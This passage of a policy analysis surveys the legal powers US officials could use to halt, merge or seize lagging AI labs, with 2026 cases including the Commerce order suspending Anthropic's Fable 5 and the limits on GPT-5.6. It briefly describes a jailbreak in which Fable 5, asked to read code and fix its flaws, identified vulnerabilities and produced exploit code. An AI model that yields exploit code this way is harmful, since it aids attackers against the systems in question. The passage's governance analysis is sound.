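
The president's power under the Defense Production Act might also have expired. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026. *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the Senate Appropriations Committee's text for a stopgap spending act, moved the expiry date to 11 December. President Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In October he announced that he would use the Defense Production Act to boost fuel production.

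Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that by early December the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap, to run until 31 March. If Congress left the Defense Production Act out of it, Title I would lapse again. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few sections that never expire. They include those on voluntary agreements between companies and on protection from damages, but not the powers over chips.

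### Making companies report their training runs

The act also lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in a 2023 order that imposed reporting duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers had to report safety-test results, current and planned training runs, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. Companies also had to report the location and size of any computing cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at full speed, a cluster at that threshold would take about 12 days to reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold for models.

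Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised a rule that would have required quarterly reports. A president could restore the reporting duty with a new order whenever the act is in force. Critics argued that Congress intended the power to collect information for studying industrial capacity, not for collecting safety tests on software, but no court settled the question before Trump revoked the order. The Cairo Review argues that the order still had a lasting effect, because it made it seem normal for the government to have exceptional visibility into large models and clusters.

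Unlike most of the president's other powers, a revived reporting rule would apply to training, but it would only require developers to disclose it. Officials would learn when a rival planned its final training run and would need another law to prevent it.

### Export controls and foreign staff

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The Act has no expiry date, and Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. As the law firm Steptoe explains, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States also counts under the Act as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

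That rule is why Commerce's June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted access by nationality, even for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Both models were already finished, and the order did not forbid Anthropic to train another.

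A similar letter about an unfinished model would bar a lagging lab's foreign researchers from working on it, but US citizens and permanent residents could continue. If a third of the research team were in the country on temporary visas, training would slow down but would not have to stop.

Even the restriction on access had a disputed legal basis. Steptoe reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "highly questionable" and the deemed-export controls "just absurd". The Commerce Department's older guidance to cloud companies had generally treated the use of a remote computer as a service rather than an export of the software on it.

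But a lab would find the restriction hard to challenge. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to sue federal agencies. The lab would have to persuade a judge that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, so a restriction with a weak legal basis could easily last longer than the three-month domestic lag.

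### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad.

A determined government lawyer might try to apply the act to a US lab, citing Chinese theft of AGI as the threat and the lab's overseas shareholders as the foreign interest. The act also lets the president prohibit the "use" of property, which might include using chips to train a model. But judges would probably reject this argument because it would also give the president control over almost every listed company in the country.

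In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court rejected a less strained reading of the act, holding by six votes to three that the power to regulate imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The act is much more useful against foreigners. It could help the president stop a foreign investor from funding a rival, or a Chinese lab from renting American data centres, but neither measure would stop a well-funded US company from training models.

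### Patents, government contracts, land and electricity

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. The order lasts a year, and the office can renew it. The applicant can't publish the invention but can generally go on using it. Labs tend to keep their training methods as trade secrets, and the office can't issue an order if a lab never applies for a patent.

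The Pentagon can designate a company a supply-chain risk, as it did with Anthropic, and exclude it from contracts for sensitive military systems. Congress created this power to keep adversaries from sabotaging or spying on those systems through suppliers. A lagging developer designated this way could lose its defence revenue and other customers, but it could keep training models as long as investors funded it.

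The government has more influence over a lab that builds on federal land or sells to federal agencies. It can write security rules, inspections and priority access into a lease or contract, and can usually cancel a contract at will. These terms bind only companies that accept them, but a lab that needs land and power quickly may accept many conditions.

Officials could also interrupt training less obviously, by redirecting electricity. A September 2026 order gave the interior and energy secretaries independent Defense Production Act powers over energy production, distribution and use, according to Mondaq's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under The Defense Production Act*. In December the Interior Department issued procedures for rated orders and allocations of energy, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026).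 Officials might use powers like these to send a power station's output to a military base or to the leader's data centre instead of a rival's. The legal objections would be much the same as for chips, but the order would look like an ordinary energy decision, and the rival might lose weeks trying to show that it was really about AI.

### Seizing a lab

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the seizure was unlawful because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution authorized it.

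Courts have since relied mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its expressed or implied will.

An order to stop training, with no statute behind it, would at best fall in the uncertain category. Seizing a lab would probably fall in the weakest one. The original Defense Production Act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A judge could conclude that Congress had considered making the power permanent and decided against it.

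One old seizure law, the Selective Service Act of 1948, still lets the president take over a plant if its owner refuses a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. A general-purpose AI model hardly fits that description, and a lagging lab could keep its property by accepting the order.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. That requirement makes a taking expensive but seldom prevents it. The owner usually has to sue for the money in the Court of Federal Claims, which can take years. The Treasury can pay the judgment from a permanent fund without another vote in Congress.

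The government would almost certainly have to compensate a rival if it physically moved the rival's chips to the leader. It might not have to pay for ordering the rival to switch them off if judges followed the gold-mine case, although courts have since given more weight to investors' losses. A government that wanted to save money might therefore prefer halting a rival to owning it.

### Free speech and competition law

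In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The case concerned encryption programs that a law professor wanted to post online. But courts have let the government regulate what code does more freely than what it expresses, and it is uncertain how they would treat model weights, which no human writes or can read directly. A First Amendment argument would be most useful to someone who wanted to publish an open-weight model. It would help the two domestic rivals much less, because they would be training in private.

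Merging those rivals into the leader would combine the country's three leading AI labs. That would clearly be open to challenge under the Clayton Act, which forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could decline to object, but state attorneys general and companies harmed by the merger could still sue.

The Defense Production Act's provisions on voluntary agreements offer companies partial protection by giving them a defence against antitrust claims over actions they take to carry out such an agreement. In June 2026, Trump used the provisions to let munitions makers collaborate in ways that might otherwise be considered anti-competitive, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*.

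Three AI labs could use such an agreement to share security information or perhaps to slow down together, but it would be a doubtful basis for a full merger. The munitions plan also took nine months to launch, three times as long as the domestic lag in the example.

### What a court could do in three months

A lagging lab ordered to stop would go to court at once. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, usually for up to two weeks, and a longer preliminary injunction after a hearing. To get the injunction, the lab would have to show that it would probably win the case, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favoured an injunction.

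A lab seeking an injunction could easily present losing a race to AGI as irreparable harm, but it would have more difficulty showing that the injunction served the public interest. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises, largely because it accepted senior officers' assessment of the danger to the fleet. A judge might likewise accept generals' assessment that a second AGI project threatened the country, and might read classified evidence that the lab couldn't see.

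Judges are less willing to defer to the government on whether Congress granted a power than on whether a technology is safe. Truman lost on the question of authority during the Korean War, when the Supreme Court ruled against his seizure of steel mills. A lab challenging a ban on training would therefore do better to argue that the Defense Production Act doesn't authorize the ban than that its AGI would be safe.

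Courts can move quickly in urgent cases. In September 2020 the video app TikTok sued over a ban on new downloads and won an injunction nine days later, hours before the ban was due to take effect. A judge ruled for the steel companies three weeks after the seizure, but an appeals court suspended his order the next day, and the Supreme Court did not rule until 55 days after the seizure.

On the steel timetable, a domestic rival ordered to stop in month zero would lose almost two months. It would reach AGI just before month five, still ahead of the Chinese lab, and the interruption would be too short to count as a halt under the three-month test. But if the Supreme Court let the order stand during the case, the Chinese lab could well reach AGI first.

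### Bills before Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would prohibit developers from releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The minimum penalty would be $1 million a day, or $365 million for a year of violations, which a leading lab could afford. The bill regulates release outside the company, so a rival could still train AGI and use it internally.

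The bill would also require the department to develop options for "regulatory or governmental oversight, including potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn uses the same phrase about "potential nationalization", which The Cairo Review interprets as an early sign of contingency planning and not as an immediate plan.

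Neither text would nationalise a company, and neither is law. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, though the senators could reintroduce it.

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 but narrow Title I. A president could use the priorities power only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

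Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, so the new condition would hardly slow a president who wanted a rival's chips. A proposed amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) would limit control over the civilian distribution of any material to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. That would still be six times as long as the domestic lag.

### Which steps would need Congress

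| Step | Available at once | Needs a stretched reading of the law | Needs Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Voluntary testing; reporting duties while the Defense Production Act is in force, though no court has tested them | Reporting duties based on other laws | A permanent reporting law |
| Impose security | Conditions in federal contracts and leases | Export controls or the Defense Production Act as a general security code | A duty on every lab |
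| Control releases | Limits on access by foreign nationals, on disputed legal grounds | Limits on access by US citizens | A licensing system for all releases |
| Halt | A request that the company accepts | Orders that divert a rival's chips or power, or forbid it to use them | A direct ban on training |
| Consolidate | A merger that the companies want, at some risk of antitrust suits | A merger under a voluntary agreement | A forced merger |
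| Own | Buying shares from willing sellers, if money is available | Seizure under the 1948 act | Seizure in almost any other case |

A president who wanted to halt a rival developer without waiting for Congress would have the best chance in court with a rated order for the chips the rival rents. A rated order, issued under the Defense Production Act, requires a supplier to serve the government before its other customers. The government uses such orders routinely, and a judge could uphold one without deciding anything about AGI. The approach would work only if the Act was in force at the time, the rival didn't own its data centres, and the government had a real defence use for the chips.

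## What the US government has done with frontier labs so far

In February 2026, the Trump administration threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use the company's models, and was not trying to stop Anthropic from building them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic won a $200 million defence contract in summer 2025, and in early 2026 it was the only AI company whose models ran on the Pentagon's classified networks. It would not let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to accept "all lawful use" of the Claude models.

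If Amodei refused, Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act to force compliance, on doubtful legal authority. Or he might designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies such as Huawei that are tied to hostile states. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* points out that the two threats contradict each other. Invoking the Act would imply that the military can't do without Claude, while the designation would imply that Claude is too dangerous for the military or its suppliers to buy. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but this doesn't affect the argument.

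The Pentagon went ahead with the label. The label stopped the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Anthropic sued, and the lawsuit was still going on in mid-June, according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The same article says that the company and the Defense Department had reached a negotiated resolution. These two claims seem to conflict unless the resolution covered only part of the dispute, so the current status of the case is uncertain.

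Google, OpenAI and xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" terms, so Hegseth could punish Anthropic and still expect to have other frontier models to use.

The government was also half-hearted in punishing Anthropic. While some officials planned to phase out the company's models over six months, the National Security Agency was using its Mythos model to look for flaws in Microsoft's software, as Platformer reported in May.

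### From dismissing safety concerns to testing models

The Trump administration initially had little interest in restraining AI developers. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office, and three days later signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors. An official who believes that would be suspicious of a leading lab that asked the government to shut down its lagging rivals.

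In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the old standards would no longer limit innovators.

Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the White House to consider government review of new models before release, an idea Trump's officials had mocked when Biden's administration pursued it. Anthropic gave a small group of companies a preview of Mythos in April 2026, and the White House was discussing such reviews by early May.

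Trump quietly signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, less than two weeks after he postponed a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start. An earlier draft had proposed that the government prescreen AI products under what the draft called a voluntary scheme. The final version kept a voluntary period of early access but explicitly ruled out reading the order as a licensing requirement, according to The Washington Times (2026).

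The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to pick those partners. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set this up.

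These rules don't depend on a company's place in the race. A lab three months behind the leader would receive the same invitation three months later, when its own model became good enough at hacking. The order also leaves out much of what would matter about AGI, including training, companies' internal use of their own models, and any system that is excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking.

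### The Fable 5 shutdown

Ten days after signing an order that promised not to require permission for releases, the administration forced a leading lab to withdraw one.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems. The administration had tried and failed to stop the company from releasing them, according to an Axios report cited by the Miami Herald.

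At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick's department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Willison used a script to query Fable 5 about once a minute, and reports in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the model stopped responding at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

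Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had lost a commercial product. Its other models stayed available.

#### The disputed evidence

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the company had received only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

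The report behind the directive came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later repeated the work with other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models, including the company's Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration.

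A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release had triggered the export controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). By that account, officials objected to the company's behaviour as much as to the flaw.

Anthropic had an interest in making the flaw look small, and it ran the comparison tests itself, but its case is fairly strong. It named the models it had tested, some of which anyone could try. It also says that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's experts thought well of the safeguards that the department had considered too weak.

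#### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic complied at once and negotiated. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction (Fortune, 2026). On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

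Anthropic had to make concessions in return. It trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, and says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, which then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to warn the government quickly of serious jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

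According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls also mentions an agreement to work with the government on protocols for future releases. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licensing requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

A dispute over one narrow technique gave officials a say in how Anthropic would release models it hadn't yet built. Congress had passed no new law, and the executive order had ruled out mandatory permission only four weeks earlier. This is an example of soft nationalisation, since the state gained lasting influence over a company without buying a share of it.

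The shutdown applied to Anthropic, a leading developer, but not to its competitors. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, as did Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that found the same flaws when Anthropic tested it. The controls lasted 18 days. In recent years, a leading model has typically held first place for about seven weeks, so Anthropic lost more than a third of the time it could normally expect to sell the best model available.

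Anthropic could continue training while the controls were in place, so they did not amount to a halt. The company launched a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, as the controls ended.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

Anthropic's models were still unavailable when Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time that the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Given the earlier attempt to stop Fable 5, OpenAI's agreement may be more novel than the request.

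OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The company said publicly that it would have preferred a different kind of launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions while CAISI tested the model, and that they were still there when the administration lifted the limits. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, two weeks after news of the request. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with officials.

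Officials evidently cared about what the models could do, since they held back OpenAI's best model even though the company had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms. A grudge could partly explain the shutdown of Fable 5, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, but it would not explain the treatment of OpenAI.

Officials were gentler with OpenAI, which received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received a legal order after its own. Perhaps this was because OpenAI did as officials asked, while Anthropic had released Fable 5 against their wishes. Anthropic's history of conflict with the administration may also have mattered. If so, a forecast based only on who is ahead would omit an important factor, because a lagging lab with allies in the White House could be safer from government intervention than a leader without them.

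In the summer of 2026, officials restrained the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, but appear to have left at least two of their competitors alone. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) describes Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as trying aggressively to catch up. Both released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6, apparently without needing the government to approve their customers.

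This is roughly what capability-based controls would produce. Under the takeover prediction, the government would do the reverse after AGI, backing the leading company and stopping the others.

### Shares in AI companies and talk of nationalisation

In June 2026 Trump began talking about the government owning part of the AI industry. He told reporters on Air Force One that investing in AI companies could "create almost a partnership with the American public", and said a few days later that he would invite 12 or 15 executives to discuss giving something back. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), a hostile opinion piece that quotes news reports of these remarks, notes that his government had already taken stakes in Intel and US Steel.

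In early July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, to ease political pressure.

A 5% stake would give the government money but little control, because an ordinary minority shareholder can't order a company to stop a training run. The number of executives Trump wanted to invite matters more, because the government's incentives would depend on how many companies it held shares in. If it held shares in a dozen AI companies, closing two of them would reduce the value of its own holdings, or the public's if the shares went to citizens, as Trump suggested. It would have a financial reason to close the leader's competitors if it held shares only in the leader.

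Company leaders had been discussing full nationalisation since the Pentagon dispute. Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, warned that if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and snubbed the military, the government would nationalise its technology. Musk replied, "Good point." Altman said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he didn't think this very likely on the current trajectory. Futurism collected all three remarks.

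None of these comments is strong evidence. Karp's company sells to the military, and his warning also rebuked technology companies that are reluctant to do so. Altman spoke while OpenAI's main competitor was under attack for refusing to cooperate. But the comments do show that the heads of leading labs had thought about a government takeover well before anyone claimed to have AGI, and that one of them wasn't opposed to it in principle. Altman's remark is more relevant to the companies in second and third place, because a single government project would need their leaders to agree to join it, or at least not to fight it.

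### The September accord and the two task forces

By autumn the administration had returned to voluntary agreements. On 29 September Trump announced an accord with the heads of leading technology companies, along with another executive order. At the announcement, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

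The companies promised to set up strong internal controls that track what their AI can do, create internal teams for this, work with independent outside auditors, and form an independent committee to supervise the teams. iDNES.cz (2026) reports that Trump doesn't share the fear that AI could escape human control and maintains that nobody can curb its development.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role. If the 120 days began with the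 announcement, the report is due in early February 2027.

Clayton is a corporate lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. In a television interview on 30 September, he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models because other countries would carry on while the United States backed away. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he thinks existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with much of the harm, and that he compares AI to aviation, where the government promoted both the industry and its safety.

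The task force met for the first time in mid-October. It commissioned the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (RedState, *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026). It also told AI labs to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). These subjects concern what AI systems might do to the public. They don't include how many American companies should have AGI, although the advisers could raise that question under control.

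The government's refusal to slow AI development may not protect lagging labs from a halt, because an official could take two rivals' chips, give them to the leader and describe this as acceleration. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". He was talking about the country, and an administration that cared above all about the country being first could accept a policy that left some US companies permanently behind.

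On 3 December the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

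Meta and SpaceX face the same deadlines as the companies they are trying to catch. That fits the prediction that Washington would treat every lab alike, but the prediction is about binding controls and these are promises. They are also slower than Lutnick's letter, which took effect within an evening. The deadline for minimum standards falls four months after the accord, which is a month longer than the domestic lag in the running example.

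The Justice Department has its own task force. A memorandum of 13 October, which the department made public on 5 November, instructs it to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend enforcement priorities, and advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force's main targets are foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other unlawful purposes. At its request, prosecutors must tell it when they want to open an investigation or bring charges in a case involving AI. National Law Review predicts that this will slow investigations.

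The memorandum is about protecting American AI companies from theft and misuse, and it gives prosecutors no role in deciding which of those companies should survive. Being behind the leader isn't an offence, though the Justice Department could prosecute a lagging lab that broke the law, and that might delay the lab's work.

### The midterms and public opinion

The November elections gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress. Platformer reported that supporters and opponents of AI regulation had raised $265 million for the campaign by late February, with the opponents raising much more than the supporters. Many other issues were at stake, so the result doesn't show that voters chose on the basis of AI.

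From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to summon officials and company heads and ask why a model was withheld, which could make another secretive letter more embarrassing. But every action against a lab in 2026 came from the executive branch, without a vote in Congress. The new majority can't easily take those powers away from Trump, because he can veto legislation.

Most Americans want AI safety rules even if the rules slow development somewhat, but supporters of such rules can still oppose nationalising a company or closing one because it trails the leader.

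The Pentagon dispute suggests that public opinion does not restrain officials much. Anthropic was asking for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and Platformer judges those limits to be about as popular as any policy in the polls. A lab with far less appealing reasons to stay open, such as preventing losses for its investors, could hardly count on public sympathy.

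### Why AGI could change how the government behaves

Officials did not close a lagging lab in any of these cases, or take anything from one to help the leader. This fits the two predictions in which the rivals survive, but it is weak evidence for them. The takeover prediction is about what the government would do once a company had AGI, and most of the reasons to close a rival would arise only then. Even an administration fully prepared to close Meta's AI lab after AGI would have left it alone in July 2026.

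The absence of closures should change anyone's mind very little. Suppose, hypothetically, that a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that this administration would close rival labs after AGI. Suppose also that an administration that would do so had only a 2% chance of closing a lab in 2026, and that any other administration had no chance of closing one. After seeing no closure, the forecaster should lower the 30% to 29.6%.

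The record is more useful as evidence of what officials can do and how they prefer to do it. They have acted against individual companies, got results within hours in one case, and relied more on letters, requests and bargaining than on formal rules. Those habits would probably survive the arrival of AGI, so officials would quite likely be quick to ask two domestic rivals to pause their training, whatever happened afterwards.

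Officials' aims could change much more. In 2026 they mostly worried about who might get hold of a finished model, so they controlled releases. With AGI, a large part of the danger and most of the advantage would come from what the developer did with it internally. Limiting who could be a customer wouldn't address either, so officials would have to inspect, restrict or take control of the company's own use of its models. They haven't yet done any of these to a lab against its will.

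The lead among the companies has also changed hands every few weeks or months, so an official who closed the second-place lab in June might have closed the lab that would have led in August. If AGI sped up the leader's research enough, the ranking could look permanent, and officials would then have less reason to keep the other labs as insurance.

The administration's change of mind about reviewing AI models is the best reason not to assume that it will keep acting as it did in 2026. Officials ridiculed government review for more than a year, but were considering it about a month after the Mythos preview appeared. One model that was very good at hacking was enough to change their position. If a company showed them a system that could do nearly all intellectual work, they could change their views on its rivals just as abruptly.

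## Whether officials would act in time

If US officials changed their minds, it would affect the leader's domestic rivals only if the government acted before those rivals reached AGI. In the running example, officials have three months. The comparisons here use four months, which is within the range of recent gaps between US companies and gives the government slightly more time.

Some evidence comes from historical cases in which a government had to decide what to do about several domestic projects developing a strategic technology, and from more recent simulations in which people play officials facing AGI. The historical cases are few, and none involved a technology that could improve itself. The simulations are limited because players can close a company without being sued or losing an election.

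### Radio and aircraft in the First World War

The US government's fastest takeover of a new technology came on 6 April 1917, the day the country entered the First World War. President Wilson ordered the Navy to take over the private radio stations it needed and close the rest. He could act at once because the Radio Act of 1912 already let the president close or use any station in wartime, with compensation for the owners. Congress had passed that law 120 days after the *Titanic* sank, but it had been working on radio bills before the disaster.

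The Navy kept useful commercial stations on the air under its control. Amateurs had to shut down because they could interfere with military traffic and contributed little to the war, and they couldn't transmit again until October 1919. The companies that made radio equipment were the real technical rivals, and they did well. The Navy gave them large orders and protected them from each other's patent suits, so each could use the others' inventions.

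After the war Josephus Daniels, the Navy secretary, asked Congress to make the naval monopoly permanent. A House committee shelved his bill in January 1919, and the commercial stations went back to their owners in March 1920. Naval officers still feared that General Electric would sell its best transmitters to the British-controlled Marconi company. They encouraged General Electric to set up an American company instead, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which bought Marconi's US business and soon pooled patents with AT&T and Westinghouse. The government had helped to consolidate an industry without owning it. But RCA was founded 11 months after the war ended, and in 1930 the Justice Department sued to break up the arrangement.

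The government used the threat of seizing patents to keep smaller aircraft companies in business. The leading companies, Wright-Martin and Curtiss, could have shut out their competitors without government help because they held patents that other manufacturers could hardly avoid using. The threat of lawsuits and high royalties discouraged production. In March 1917 Congress voted money to buy or condemn the patents, and in late July, about three and a half months after the declaration of war, the manufacturers agreed to a pool. Any member could use the patents for $200 per aircraft, of which $175 went to Wright-Martin and Curtiss.

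It did so because it wanted far more aircraft than any one company could build, and a factory, with its trained workers, is hard to hand to a competitor. AI is different because a leader with AGI could run more copies of it on a rival's chips within days or weeks. Officials who wanted as much AGI as possible might therefore take the rival's data centres rather than let the rival keep working.

### The atomic bomb

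Albert Einstein's letter warning that an atomic bomb might be possible reached President Roosevelt in October 1939. The Army had firm control of the American bomb project by September 1942, nearly three years later.

No private company had an atomic bomb project to close. University teams did most of the early research, and they were easy to merge because they depended on government money. In early 1942, groups working on a nuclear chain reaction at Columbia and Princeton moved to Chicago. When officials didn't know which method would work, they kept several going, so the Army paid for more than one way of enriching uranium as well as for reactors to make plutonium.

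The closest thing to a lagging domestic rival was a small Navy project in which the physicist Philip Abelson was enriching uranium by a method the Army had rejected. The Navy mainly hoped to use the uranium in submarine engines. Roosevelt left the Navy out of the bomb project, but nobody shut Abelson's work down. In 1944, when the Army's enrichment plants were in difficulty, Robert Oppenheimer learned how far Abelson had got. The Army quickly built a large copy of his plant, and its output fed the main ones. If the government had closed every project except the Army's, it would have lost this help, though Abelson's small plant could never have produced a bomb by itself.

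The government gained a legal monopoly over atomic energy only when President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, 360 days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over on 1 January 1947. Much of the delay came from an argument about how much power the armed forces should have over the commission. The Act made the government the owner of all material that could fuel a bomb and of the plants that produced it in quantity. It also made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone created it. Companies ran government plants under contract but couldn't own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954.

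The Act is the best precedent for the prediction that a government would allow only one AGI project. But it kept companies out of a field they had not yet entered. An equivalent law for AGI would have to remove companies that already had investors, customers and lobbyists, so it would probably take longer to pass. Even on the 1946 timetable, a rival four months behind the leader would have had AGI for nearly eight months by the time the president signed the bill.

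### Cryptography

The US government's attempt to contain strong encryption went badly, partly because it reacted after the technology had begun to spread. Academics published the ideas behind modern public-key encryption in the late 1970s. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions but, after protests, withdrew both within months.

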